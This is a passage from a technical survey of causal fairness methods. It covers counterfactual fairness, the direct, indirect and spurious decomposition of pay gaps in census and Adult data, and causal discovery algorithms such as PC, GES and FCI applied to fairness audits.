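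- **Use the noise terms.** The developer assumes that each attribute is a function of its causes plus a noise term, as in the hours equation, and predicts from the noise.

Kusner and colleagues tried the second and third methods on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The typical error was 0.873 for a model with all the inputs, including race and sex, and 0.894 for a model without those two. The model based on knowledge had an error of 0.929 and the one based on noise terms had an error of 0.918, which is 5 to 6 percent worse than the full model. To check the first two models for fairness, they simulated students of another race or sex from their own assumed equations. Both models' predictions changed with race but hardly with sex, though this finding is only as reliable as the equations.

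### Why the data and the graph are not enough

The main technical objection concerns these equations. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that individual effects cannot be identified from observational data if any mediator lies between the protected attribute and the outcome, even when the auditor knows the full graph and there are no hidden common causes.

The proof uses two versions of each mediator, such as the hours a person would work as a woman and the hours the same person would work as a man. The same unmeasured factors affect both versions. Data on women show how the first version varies across people, and data on men show how the second does. But nobody's record contains both, so the data cannot show which values occur together in the same person.

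Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a start-up that sets salaries according to performance. Let X be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, W be performance and Y be salary, with W and Y measured from the women's average. U_W and U_Y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Salary is Y = X + W + U_Y, and there are two candidate equations for performance:

- Model 1: W = −X + U_W
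- Model 2: W = −X + U_W for women, and W = −X − U_W for men

Both models have the same graph. They also generate the same data, because U_W is symmetric around zero and reversing its sign does not change its distribution. But they disagree about individuals. Take a man with a performance of 0.5, a U_Y of 0 and therefore a salary of 1.5:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| His U_W | 1.5 | −1.5 |
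| His performance as a woman | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| His salary as a woman | 1.5 | −1.5 |

In Model 1 his sex makes no difference to his salary, while in Model 2 it makes a difference of 3.

Model 2 is hard to believe, because it implies that whatever makes someone perform well as a woman would make the same person perform badly as a man. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's performance as a woman and as a man, which is 1 in Model 1 and −1 in Model 2. An intermediate value such as 0.5 fits the data equally well, and is quite plausible because some traits may help one sex at work more than the other.

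Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations in a causal model are "in general unfalsifiable" even with experiments on every variable, and they say analysts should treat them as provisional conjectures. Their algorithm therefore takes the causal model as given. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that this approach assumes far more than a causal graph does, and would require knowing decision-makers' intentions or how companies' internal systems work.

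Silva, one of the original authors, responded in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), which recommends reporting a range of answers when the data do not determine a single one. In the start-up example, the man's expected performance as a woman is 1.5 × ρ, so without further assumptions it could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. If the auditor assumes that ρ is not negative, the range is 0 to 1.5. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, but the range may be too wide for the auditor to decide whether a model passes.

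Some useful conclusions need weaker assumptions. Silva considers two college applicants with the same score, one of whom has a disability that could only have lowered it. The disabled applicant would have scored at least as well without the disability, and the other applicant would have scored no better with it. If a model's prediction rises with both the score an applicant would get with the disability and the score they would get without it, the model must rank the disabled applicant at least as high as the other. The same argument applies to a man and a woman who both work 40 hours, if nobody would work fewer hours as a man than as a woman.

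### Effects that cancel, and associations that are not effects

If Model 1 is correct, women perform one unit better than they would as men, and the executive who sets salaries pays men one unit more for the same performance. The two effects cancel for every employee, so the salaries satisfy counterfactual fairness. Plečko and Bareinboim object that the executive still discriminates directly against women, who deserve higher pay for their better work.

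Silva replies that the criterion was designed for building predictors, and that salaries set by an executive are not predictions. In this example, a counterfactually fair predictor of salary would use only U_W, the part of performance that sex does not affect. A developer who thinks women should get credit for their better performance can use a path-specific version of the criterion, which allows sex to affect the prediction through performance. Kusner and colleagues included such a version in the appendix to their original paper.

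This reply only partly answers the objection. Since U_W equals W + X, the predictor that Silva describes also gives a man one unit more than a woman with the same performance. Whether that is unfair depends on whether people should be treated alike when their performance is equal or when their unmeasured factors are equal. Counterfactual fairness assumes the second. An auditor who cares about the first needs to report the direct and indirect effects separately, because a model could pass the overall test even when both are present.

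Plečko and Bareinboim also object to how the criterion handles spurious association, meaning association that does not come from an effect of the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues wrote that the set of protected attributes should typically include the causes of its members. For example, if race is protected, the mother's race should be too. Plečko and Bareinboim read this as ruling out unmeasured common causes. In the Adult dataset, they found that sex is associated with both age and race (p < 0.001 for each), and no recorded variable explains why.

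Silva answers that the passage was a suggestion for choosing protected attributes and accepts blame for its confusing wording. He also notes that the same paragraph explicitly allows a model to use causes of the protected attribute. So the criterion neither forbids spurious association nor detects it. Changing a woman's sex would not change her age, so a model that predicts income from age alone is counterfactually fair, even if it predicts higher incomes for men because the men in the dataset are older.

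### Does the criterion reduce to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness nearly amounts to demographic parity, and they offer a proof in each direction. If the two were equivalent, auditors could drop the causal equations and compare the predictions for men and women.

The proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity assumes that the protected attribute is independent of the unmeasured factors. If every woman in the population were a man instead, a counterfactually fair model would still make the same prediction for each of them. Because sex is independent of the unmeasured factors, these counterfactual men would have the same mix of attributes as the actual men, and so the same mix of predictions. Men and women must therefore already receive high predictions equally often.

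Silva accepts this for models that use only the unmeasured factors and the attributes that sex affects. It fails for a model that also uses a variable associated with sex but not affected by it, such as age in the Adult dataset.

Where counterfactual fairness implies parity, auditors have a simple test, because evidence against parity is also evidence against counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this implication for the Berkeley case, assuming no confounding. By that test, the 14-point gap in Berkeley's admissions would count as unfair even if women were rejected more often only because of the departments they chose. Kusner and colleagues would accept such a gap if applicants controlled their choice of department, which is one reason they proposed the path-specific version.

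The proof in the other direction is more contentious. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity, define an unmeasured variable equal to its output, and construct a causal model in which sex does not affect that variable. Changing a person's sex in this causal model leaves the output unchanged, so the predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva objects that calling a quantity an unmeasured cause does not make it one. To show what goes wrong, Silva considers a model that measures how far each person is from the average of their own group:

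score = (performance − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Men's and women's scores then have the same distribution, so parity holds. The man in the start-up example has a score of 1.5. If he were a woman, his score would have a mean of 1.5 × ρ and a variance of 1 − ρ². The model is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, which no data can establish.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity may not be enough once someone has specified a causal model, and say that their result applies when the analyst is free to build one. This concession means that Silva is right about audits. The causal model is supposed to describe how sex affects people's work and education, so an auditor cannot choose one to make the predictor pass.

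Rosenblatt and Witter also report that, on several datasets, two simple methods for enforcing parity were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. One of the simple methods rescales each group's predictions as Silva's example does. Silva disputes the comparison, partly because one of the three algorithms only removed the protected attributes from the inputs, an approach the original paper had argued against. Rosenblatt and Witter say they used this version because real datasets have almost no variables that are independent of the protected attributes.

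A newer result identifies a form of parity that is equivalent to counterfactual fairness under certain assumptions. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when its predictions have the same distribution in every group among people who share the same value of an unmeasured variable V. In their main example, V is a student's ability. They make three assumptions:

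- V is independent of the protected attribute.
- A person's recorded attributes and protected attribute together determine V.
- The counterfactual keeps V but draws all other noise afresh.

The proof follows the three steps. The first recovers a person's V, say v. The second changes the person's sex and draws new noise, so the recomputed attributes, and therefore the predictions, have the same distribution as those of actual people of the other sex with V = v. Requiring that a change of sex make no difference is therefore the same as requiring that the two groups' predictions have the same distribution at every value of V.

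The third assumption avoids the problem with ρ because the auditor no longer has to know how a person's own noise would carry over to the other sex. But the test then compares a man with typical women of the same ability rather than with himself as a woman.

Generali Lince and colleagues also show that enforcing ordinary parity does not ensure counterfactual fairness. In their artificial data, a higher V raises the recorded attribute in one group and lowers it in the other. Enforcing ordinary parity removed the gap between the groups but left a quarter of the original violation of counterfactual fairness. Their method removed both, with a prediction error about 18 percent larger. On the law school data, where V was estimated using Kusner and colleagues' approach, enforcing ordinary parity left 8.8 percent of the original violation, while the method of Generali Lince and colleagues left 0.9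 percent with almost the same error.

They caution that bias may persist if V depends on the protected attribute or is poorly estimated. Both risks are serious for income data. The law school records contain grades and exam scores, which are plausible evidence of ability. Adult has neither, and estimating V accurately from its entries would require any two women with the same age, education, occupation, hours and other entries to have the same V.

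## The view that a coarse graph of four groups of variables is enough

Counterfactual fairness needs an equation for each variable that sex affects, and labeling paths as fair or unfair needs the arrows between those variables. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that an auditor can explain where a gap comes from with a much coarser graph. Their standard fairness model sorts the variables into four groups:

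- X, the protected attribute, such as sex
- Z, the background variables, which X does not affect, such as age and race
- W, the mediators, which X may affect, such as education and occupation
- Y, the outcome, such as income

The graph has arrows from X to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. It also has a dashed two-headed arrow between X and Z, which allows the two to be associated for unspecified reasons. If the men in a dataset are older than the women, for example, the auditor doesn't have to explain why.

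Grouping the variables saves a lot of work. Without the survey weight and the duplicate education column, the Adult dataset has 12 attributes plus income, which makes 78 pairs of variables. An expert who draws the full graph has to consider an arrow for each pair. With the standard fairness model, the auditor only has to assign 11 attributes to Z or W and consider whether hidden causes connect the groups.

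### Splitting the observed gap into three parts

Let X be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. As before, Y(0, W(1)) is the income a person would have with sex set to "woman" but with the mediators they would have had as a man. Plečko and Bareinboim choose one group as the baseline and change its average into the other group's average in three steps. With men as the baseline, the steps are:

- direct = E[Y | men] − E[Y(0, W(1)) | men]
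- indirect = E[Y(0, W(1)) | men] − E[Y(0) | men]
- spurious = E[Y(0) | men] − E[Y | women]

When the auditor adds the three lines, the middle terms cancel, leaving the observed gap, E[Y | men] − E[Y | women]. In the spurious line, sex is "woman" in both terms, so any difference comes from the backgrounds of the men and women in the data.

Two of these averages describe men as they would have been as women, which no dataset records. The auditor can still calculate them if the graph is right. For E[Y(0, W(1)) | men], the calculation goes as follows:

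1. Find the share of men with each background z, which is P(z | 1).
2. Among men with background z, find how often each set of mediators w occurs, which is P(w | 1, z).
3. Give each man the average income of actual women with the same z and w, which is E(Y | 0, z, w).

The same reasoning for the other averages gives formulas that use only recorded data, summed over all values of z and w:

- direct = Σ [E(Y | 1, z, w) − E(Y | 0, z, w)] · P(w | 1, z) · P(z | 1)
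- indirect = Σ E(Y | 0, z, w) · [P(w | 1, z) − P(w | 0, z)] · P(z | 1)
- spurious = Σ E(Y | 0, z) · [P(z | 1) − P(z | 0)]

### Why arrows inside a group do not matter

In these formulas, w stands for a combination of values, such as "married, college degree, nurse, 36 hours a week." The auditor needs to know how often each combination occurs and what people with it earn. The result is the same whether marriage affected education or education affected marriage.

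Plečko and Bareinboim prove that two detailed graphs that reduce to the same four groups give the same direct, indirect and spurious effects. The theorem covers averages over the whole population, over one group such as men, and over people who share a background. Nabi and Shpitser's arrow from marital status to education, which Zanna and Sano leave out, therefore does not change any of the three effects.

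The coarse graph gives a single indirect effect for all the mediators. Nabi and Shpitser's graph of Adult has eight causal paths, seven of which run through mediators. Nabi and Shpitser label four of those seven unfair and three fair, but the standard fairness model combines them all in the indirect effect. In Plečko and Bareinboim's basic procedure, the auditor can accept differences that come through Z, through W, through both or through neither. Someone who accepts the influence of occupation but objects to that of marital status needs a finer graph. Plečko and Bareinboim devote a chapter of their 2024 monograph to such cases.

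### What the auditor must still assume

The standard fairness model assumes that no two groups share a hidden common cause, except possibly X and Z. Plečko and Bareinboim work out what happens if this assumption fails.

| Groups that share a hidden cause | Total and spurious effects | Direct and indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| W and Y | Same formulas still work | Not identifiable unless splitting W helps |
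| Z and Y | Not identifiable unless splitting Z helps | Not identifiable unless splitting Z helps |
| X and W | Not identifiable unless splitting W helps | Not identifiable unless splitting W helps |
| Z and W | Not identifiable unless splitting both helps | Not identifiable unless splitting both helps |
| X and Y | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |

The first row follows from the rules for blocked paths. Suppose that rich parents help a person get a degree and also use their contacts to help that person get a better-paid job. Education is then a collider on the path sex → education ← parents' wealth → income. Comparing men and women with the same education opens that path, which distorts estimates of the direct and indirect effects. Estimating the total effect does not require holding education fixed, so that estimate is unaffected.

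Background variables can cause the same problem. If a hidden cause affects both region and income, and region has an unexplained link with sex, then holding region fixed creates an association between sex and the hidden cause. Splitting a group into its separate variables sometimes helps, because the arrows inside the group can matter when the absence of some of them allows a different calculation.

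The auditor also needs data on men and women with comparable backgrounds and jobs. If no woman in the data has a certain combination of background and job, the auditor can't calculate E(Y | 0, z, w) for it directly and has to estimate it from women with similar backgrounds and jobs.

### The census pay example

*Census Dataset Analysis*, a worked example for Plečko and Bareinboim's software package faircause, applies the method to US government employees in 2018 census data. It uses the first 20,000 records. The background variables are age, race, Hispanic origin, citizenship, whether the person was born in the US, and economic region. The mediators are marital status, family size, number of children, education, level of English, weekly hours, weeks worked, occupation and industry.

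Men's average recorded pay was $15,054 a year higher than women's. The table shows how much each part contributed to men's advantage.

| Part | Contribution | 95% margin of error | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $10,891 | ± $443 | 72% |
| Indirect | $5,190 | ± $342 | 34% |
| Spurious | −$1,027 | ± $435 | −7% |

Men would lose $10,891 on average if they earned what women with the same background and mediators earn. They would lose another $5,190 if they also had the mediators of women with the same background. They would then gain $1,027 if they also had women's backgrounds, which are associated with slightly higher pay.

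*Census Dataset Analysis* prints the direct part as −10,891. Its text makes women the baseline, but the printed software settings list "male" before "female," and all the signs fit the formula if men are the baseline. The text also gives the gap as $14,000, although the calculation beside it gives 15,054.

The software has to use models because 20,000 people are far too few to cover every combination of 15 variables, especially with detailed occupation codes. It splits the data into parts, fits machine-learning models on some and applies the models to the rest. The margins of error account for the limited sample but not for a hidden cause or a missing variable.

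This audit examines recorded pay and involves no prediction model. To audit a model, Plečko and Bareinboim add a separate node for the prediction, with arrows from X, Z and W, and calculate the same three parts for the model's outputs.

### Moving marital status from one group to the other

Experts may disagree about whether a variable belongs in Z or W. The census example treats marital status as a mediator, which assumes that sex may affect it. It treats region as a background variable, although people move for jobs and sex may affect which jobs they get.

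These choices don't change the direct effect as defined above. Its formula weights each combination by P(w | 1, z) · P(z | 1), which is simply the share of men who have both z and w:

direct = Σ [E(Y | 1, z, w) − E(Y | 0, z, w)] · P(z, w | 1).

The direct effect depends on which variables the auditor includes, not on how the auditor divides them between confounders (Z) and mediators (W). If marital status moves from W to Z, the direct effect and the gap stay the same. The indirect and spurious effects therefore have the same sum, and only the split between them changes.

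The earlier invented population shows this, in the version where 55 percent of married men have a high income and the gap is 20 points. There, 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women are married. With equal numbers of men and women, and men as the baseline, the results in percentage points are:

| Measure | Marital status in W | Marital status in Z |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect for men | 11 | 11 |
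| Indirect effect for men | 9 | 0 |
| Spurious effect | 0 | 9 |
| Direct effect for the whole population | 11 | 9.5 |
| Symmetric direct effect for men | 9.5 | 11 |

The last two rows show that other versions of the direct effect are less stable. The whole-population version weights marital status by the marriage rate among everyone, 45 percent, if it is in Z, but by the men's rate, 60 percent, if it is in W. The symmetric version averages two calculations, one that changes the direct path first and one that changes the mediators first. If marital status is a mediator, one calculation uses the men's marriage rate and the other uses the women's.

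Plečko and Bareinboim recommend the symmetric version in their 2022 manuscript because it avoids an arbitrary choice of order. Also using the 2018 census data, they calculated effects of $9,980 direct, $5,126 indirect and −$1,675 spurious. An auditor who expects a dispute about marital status has a good reason to report the plain version as well. In the census example, moving marital status would leave the $10,891 unchanged apart from estimation error and only redistribute the other $4,163.

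### Does "direct" mean that employers treat women differently?

*Census Dataset Analysis* treats the direct part as evidence of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim defend this reading in their monograph. The legal question is whether a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have fared the same, and they interpret this as changing the attribute while holding everything else constant.

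The calculation holds only the listed variables constant. In the census example, "similarly situated" means having the same values for 15 variables, and work experience is not one of them. The direct effect therefore includes every influence of sex on pay that does not pass through those variables.

Suppose that employers pay everyone $30,000 plus $1,000 for each year of experience, whatever their sex. Among people with the same listed entries, men have four more years of experience than women. An auditor who left out experience would find a direct effect of $4,000, even though employers pay men and women with equal experience the same. If the auditor added experience to the mediators, the $4,000 would become part of the indirect effect.

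More generally, if experience has the same value for everyone, then

measured direct effect = α + γδ,

where α is the difference in pay between men and women who also have equal experience, γ is the value of a year of experience, and δ is the gap in experience that remains among people with the same listed entries. With γ at $1,000, a gap of only half a year would add $500, which is more than the $443 margin of error in the census example. Age and education account for some of the difference in experience between men and women, but they do not reveal who spent years out of work to raise children.

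Experience probably also affects occupation, which would make it an unrecorded common cause of a mediator and pay, as in the first row of the table of hidden causes. In that case, the $10,891 might not even equal the effect of sex that doesn't pass through the listed variables.

A missing variable can also hide unequal treatment. In the start-up example, an audit without data on performance would find a direct effect of zero, although the executive pays men more for the same performance. Adding variables does not necessarily make the direct effect a better measure of discrimination, either. If employers promote women less often, adding job rank to the mediators moves the result of that discrimination from the direct effect to the indirect effect.

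The mathematical inference behind the legal reading is sound. Under the model's assumptions, a nonzero direct effect means the graph needs an arrow from sex to pay. But that arrow covers everything from an employer's prejudice to unrecorded years of experience. The census result is therefore good evidence that the 15 variables do not explain most of the gap, but much weaker evidence of how employers behave.

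The problem is smaller for predicted income, because a developer can list every input of the model. If Z and W include all the inputs other than sex, no unlisted variable can carry the influence of sex, and the direct effect measures how the model uses the entry for sex.

### Effects that cancel

A direct effect of zero does not prove equal treatment either. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man with the same education, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. Half of the applicants are young, so the direct effect averages zero across all applicants. Among female applicants, who are younger on average, the average is 3.6 points. The full 20 points appear only when the effect is calculated separately for each age group.

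The three parts can also cancel each other out. In another of their examples, a company hires accountants by test score. Women score higher than men of the same age, and older candidates of both sexes score higher than younger ones. But the female candidates are younger, because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The indirect effect favors women by 14 points and the spurious effect favors men by the same amount, so the observed gap is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that this might be acceptable if women leave by choice, but not if bad conditions drive them out.

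A model that satisfies demographic parity may still have large direct, indirect and spurious effects. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that if the equations are linear and their coefficients are random, the most accurate linear predictor that satisfies demographic parity will almost never have all three effects at zero. They also tested three standard fairness methods on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in Florida. All three substantially reduced the gap in predictions between White and non-White people, but direct, indirect or spurious effects remained.

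### Graphs over clusters of variables

In the standard fairness model, the auditor assumes which groups of variables affect which others. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* lets the user choose the groups, which it calls clusters, and estimates the arrows between them from data. An arrow runs from one cluster to another if any variable in the first directly affects any variable in the second. Testing whole clusters for independence requires far fewer tests than testing single variables, so there are fewer chances for error.

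The arrows inside a cluster can matter for these tests, although they do not matter for the three-part split. Suppose sex affects hours, region affects occupation, and hours and occupation do not affect each other. If hours and occupation form one cluster, "work," then sex and region both have arrows into it, and it looks like a collider. But holding hours and occupation fixed does not make sex and region associated, because neither variable is affected by both sex and region. The method therefore records extra information about which clusters become associated when others are held fixed.

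The data usually do not determine the direction of every arrow. The method lists the sets of clusters that an auditor might need to adjust for under the possible graphs, and measures unfairness with each set. It then trains the prediction model with a penalty on the greatest unfairness it measured. If it cannot find a suitable set for one of the possible graphs, it splits the clusters that cause the problem and tries again.

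The fairness criterion is that setting sex and race to different values by intervention should not change the distribution of predictions, once the variables that the user accepts are also set to fixed values. The guarantees rest on faithfulness and two further assumptions:

- There are no hidden common causes among the input variables. The standard fairness model is more lenient, since it allows unexplained links between sex and background variables, such as the one with age in Adult.
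- The arrows between clusters form no loop. This depends on how the user groups the variables. If education affects marital status and marital status affects hours, then a "household" cluster and a "career" cluster would affect each other. In the standard fairness model both belong to W, so the problem does not arise.

The paper compares its method with several others on Adult over 20 runs, with sex and race as protected attributes. It measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random high earner above a random low earner, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It measures unfairness as a distance between the distributions of predictions under different interventions, where zero means no difference.

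| Method | AUC | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, no fairness penalty | 0.874 | 0.030 |
| Sex and race removed from the inputs | 0.805 | 0.018 |
| Two methods that use graphs over single variables | 0.812 and 0.764 | 0.015 for both |
| Graph over clusters | 0.829 | 0.014 |
| Only variables that sex and race do not affect | 0.709 | 0.000 |

The cluster method roughly halved unfairness compared with the unconstrained model and kept more accuracy than the other fairness methods. Its advantage in fairness over the two single-variable methods is negligible, since its result varied by about 0.010 between runs. The unfairness scores are also only as reliable as the detailed graph of the Adult dataset they are based on.

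Clusters helped more when there were many variables. In artificial linear data with 15 variables, average unfairness was 0.060 with clusters and 0.069 with both single-variable methods. In data with 45 variables, it was 0.020 with clusters and 0.040 and 0.052 with the single-variable methods. The Adult dataset has 14 attributes, which is close to the smaller case.

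## The view that the graph should be learned from data

The cluster method uses the data to determine some of the arrows. Supporters of causal discovery go further and infer most of the graph from the data, using algorithms that look for arrows consistent with the associations between variables.

One argument for learning the graph from data is that experts disagree, for example about whether marital status affects education. Experts also can't compare every possible graph. Two variables allow three graphs (an arrow either way, or none), three allow 25, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10^18. Checking the graphs for ten variables at a million per second would take about 130,000 years.

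Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, object that most research on causal fairness neglects where the graph comes from. In a longer version of the paper, Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2022) write that earlier work either assumed a known graph or derived one with a single algorithm, PC.

### How PC builds a graph

The PC algorithm is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It uses the rule for blocked paths to work back from the independences in the data to the graphs that could have produced them.

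Suppose that the six-variable graph from the Carnegie Mellon University notes is true. Its arrows are sex → hours → income, sex → education → occupation → income, and location → occupation. With perfect independence tests, PC would proceed as follows:

1. **Connect every pair of variables.** Six variables have 15 pairs, so there are 15 edges, none with a direction yet.
2. **Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent.** Location is independent of sex, hours and education, which leaves 12 edges.
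3. **Repeat the tests with one other variable held fixed.** Hours and education are independent among people of the same sex, and so are hours and occupation. Sex and occupation are independent among people with the same education. Nine edges remain.
4. **Repeat with two variables held fixed.** Among people with the same hours and occupation, income is independent of sex, education and location. Six edges remain, and they match the six arrows of the true graph.
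5. **Find the colliders.** Education and location both have an edge to occupation but not to each other, and they were independent before PC held occupation fixed. Occupation must therefore be a collider, which gives education → occupation ← location. The same reasoning gives hours → income ← occupation.
6. **Direct any other edge that has only one possible direction.** An edge qualifies if the opposite direction would create a loop or a collider that the tests have ruled out.

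In this example, the sixth step has nothing to add. PC has found four arrows but can't direct the edges between sex and hours or between sex and education. Three graphs are still possible:

- sex → hours and sex → education
- hours → sex → education
- education → sex → hours

These graphs form an equivalence class, meaning that they imply exactly the same independences. More data would not help PC choose between them.

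Time tiers like those that experts use can rule out every graph in the list except the first. If sex is in the first tier and hours and education are in later ones, the algorithm cannot draw an arrow from either of them back to sex.

In practice, independence tests are sometimes wrong. PC removes an edge whenever a test fails to find a clear association, so a small sample or an unsuitable test can lead it to remove an edge that belongs in the graph. One wrong deletion can also affect later steps, because PC chooses which variables to hold fixed from those that are still connected.

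### How GES and FCI differ

GES (greedy equivalence search) scores whole graphs instead of testing pairs of variables. It starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most. When no addition helps, it removes edges in the same way. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion:

score = log-likelihood − (k ÷ 2) × ln N,

where k is the number of parameters in the model and N is the number of records. The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data. With the 32,561 records that Binkytė and colleagues used from Adult, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 5.2 to be worth including. Like PC, GES returns an equivalence class.

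FCI (fast causal inference) starts like PC but allows for hidden common causes, so its conclusions are weaker. In the six-variable example, it would not establish that location affects occupation, because a hidden cause of both would produce the same independences. It marks the uncertain end of such an edge with a circle.

PC and GES assume that there are no hidden common causes. All three algorithms assume faithfulness, so they make errors when effects cancel exactly. Suppose that sex affects income both directly and through hours, and that the two effects cancel. Sex and income would then look independent, and PC would return sex → hours ← income, which wrongly shows income affecting hours. Selection bias, which may affect Adult, can also cause errors in the algorithms' output.

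The LiNGAM algorithm can determine the direction of every arrow, but it requires continuous variables, linear effects and noise that does not follow a normal distribution. Binkytė and colleagues could not use it on the Adult dataset, which mixes numbers and categories.

### An analysis of Adult with time tiers

Binkytė and colleagues ran PC, FCI and GES on seven variables from the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. They put age and sex in the first tier, education and marital status in the second, and type of employer, hours and income in the third. None of the three algorithms found a direct arrow from sex to income. A fourth method did, but it defines a cause differently, as something that comes before its effect and makes it more likely.

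All three algorithms left the edge between sex and age undirected, so Binkytė and colleagues calculated the effects of sex with each possible direction. They labeled age and marital status unfair and education fair, and defined "indirect discrimination" as the effect along paths that run through unfair variables only. A value of 0.1 means a 10-point advantage for men.

| | Sex → age | Age → sex |
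|---|---|---|
| Total effect under GES | 0.196 | 0.157 |
| Indirect discrimination under PC and FCI | 0.184 | −0.003 |

The direction of this edge determines whether an auditor who uses PC reports large indirect discrimination or almost none. In the COMPAS data, indirect discrimination by race under PC also varied, from 0.096 against non-White defendants to 0.064 in their favor, depending on the direction of an edge between race and age.

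For Adult, common sense narrows the range. Sex does not affect when a person was born, so an auditor can reject the arrow from sex to age and the two larger figures that depend on it. An arrow from age to sex is no more believable, but the calculation it implies may still be right. It compares men and women of the same age, which is also correct if age and sex are associated for some unrecorded reason that does not otherwise affect income.

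A larger disagreement remains even if the auditor rejects the arrow from sex to age, with indirect discrimination at −0.003 under PC but at least 0.119 under GES. Binkytė and colleagues explain that GES found only one indirect path, through marital status, while PC also found paths through education, which they count as fair. The effect along these fair paths was as high as 0.132 under PC.

That figure is hard to believe. The path sex → education → income accounted for only 0.016, so most of the 0.132 would have to come from the path sex → education → marital status → income. If sex has so little effect on income through education, it probably does not change education enough to have a large effect through marriage. The split between fair and unfair paths is therefore less reliable than the total effect.

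The paper's formula for the natural direct effect also differs from the standard one, because it weights the mediator by its distribution in the whole population instead of the reference group. This does not change the finding of no direct effect in Adult, since the effect is zero under both formulas when the graph has no direct arrow.

### A conflicting analysis

In October 2026, Zanna and colleagues published different results after running the same three algorithms on the same dataset. PC and GES both found a direct arrow from sex to income, and PC also found several indirect paths. GES found no directed path from race to income. Of the four attributes that Zanna and colleagues highlighted as relevant to fairness (race, sex, age and marital status), FCI connected only marital status to income by a fully directed path.

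| | Binkytė and colleagues | Zanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Age, sex, education, marital status, type of employer, hours, income | The same, plus at least race, occupation and relationship |
| Time order | Three tiers | Not reported |
| Threshold for independence tests | 0.01 | Not reported |
| Direct arrow from sex to income | None | Under PC and GES |

Adding variables normally makes a direct arrow from sex to income less likely, because a new mediator may account for the remaining association between them. The graph learned from the larger set of variables still had the direct arrow, possibly because the relationship variable largely repeats the information in sex and marital status. In Adult, a "husband" is a married man and a "wife" is a married woman, so sex hardly varies among married people with the same relationship entry. This overlap violates faithfulness and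 can make the algorithms add or drop arrows unpredictably.

The tests are another possible reason. Binkytė and colleagues used tests that assume age and hours are normally distributed within each combination of categories. Hours in particular fit this assumption poorly, since many people report exactly 40. Zanna and colleagues may have used tests with different assumptions.

Tiers probably explain more about the FCI results. They mainly determine the direction of arrows, and when Binkytė and colleagues ran FCI with tiers, the graph had only two undecided edges. If Zanna and colleagues used no tiers, FCI had to infer the directions from the independences alone, which would explain why it left so many unresolved.

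To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to rerun the analysis, changing one setting at a time. Until then, neither result is strong evidence about the direct arrow. The missing arrow is especially weak evidence because PC and GES can miss direct arrows that are known to exist. Zanna and Sano included direct arrows from sex and race to income in their artificial version of Adult, and neither algorithm found either one.

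Zanna and colleagues warn against overinterpreting GES's result on race. An auditor can report that the analysis identified no path from race, but not that race has no effect on income. They propose recording such qualifications in documents called Causal Cards. They also cite a 2026 comparison by Nagesh and colleagues, which found that the choice of discovery algorithm can affect fairness results in healthcare.

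### Methods that need only part of the graph

Some researchers accept that data will leave part of the graph undetermined and look for conclusions that hold anyway. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, start from the fact that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Given an equivalence class of graphs, their algorithm sorts the other variables into those that the attribute affects in every graph, in no graph, or in only some graphs.

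They prove that the uncertain category disappears if nothing in the graph affects the protected attribute. Suppose sex has an arrow to hours, and the edge between hours and occupation has no direction.

- If sex and occupation share an edge, it must point from sex to occupation, so sex affects occupation.
- If they do not share an edge, an arrow from occupation to hours would make hours a collider, which the algorithm would already have found. The arrow must run from hours to occupation, so sex affects occupation through hours.

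Either way, the auditor knows that sex affects occupation without knowing the whole graph.

Zuo and colleagues tested the approach on random linear models, where they knew the true graph. The table shows the results for models with ten variables. Unfairness is the average change in a prediction when the protected attribute changes.

| Inputs to the model | Unfairness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
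| All variables | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All except the protected attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Those that the attribute does not affect in at least one possible graph | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Those that it does not affect in any possible graph | 0.000 | 1.137 |

Accuracy fell much less on real data about 395 students, with sex as the protected attribute. In the graph, sex affected only study time, going out and two measures of alcohol use. Leaving out sex and these four variables raised the error in predicted grades from 3.49 to 3.51. Income is a harder case because sex may affect most of the useful inputs, and a similar restriction greatly reduced accuracy in the earlier comparison on Adult.

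The assumption that nothing affects sex also causes a problem in the Adult dataset. If the graph has an edge between sex and age, that edge must run from sex to age. The method would then treat age as an effect of sex and exclude it from the model, although the association must have another explanation. Zuo and colleagues assume no selection bias or hidden confounding, either of which could produce such an association.

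To avoid discarding so many inputs, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, let the model use every variable but penalize unfairness. Training minimizes

prediction error + λ × unfairness,

where unfairness compares predictions under the same kind of interventions as in the cluster method, which set the protected attribute and any variables that the user accepts. A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. On artificial data, some values of λ brought unfairness close to that of the restricted model while keeping the error close to that of a model with all inputs.

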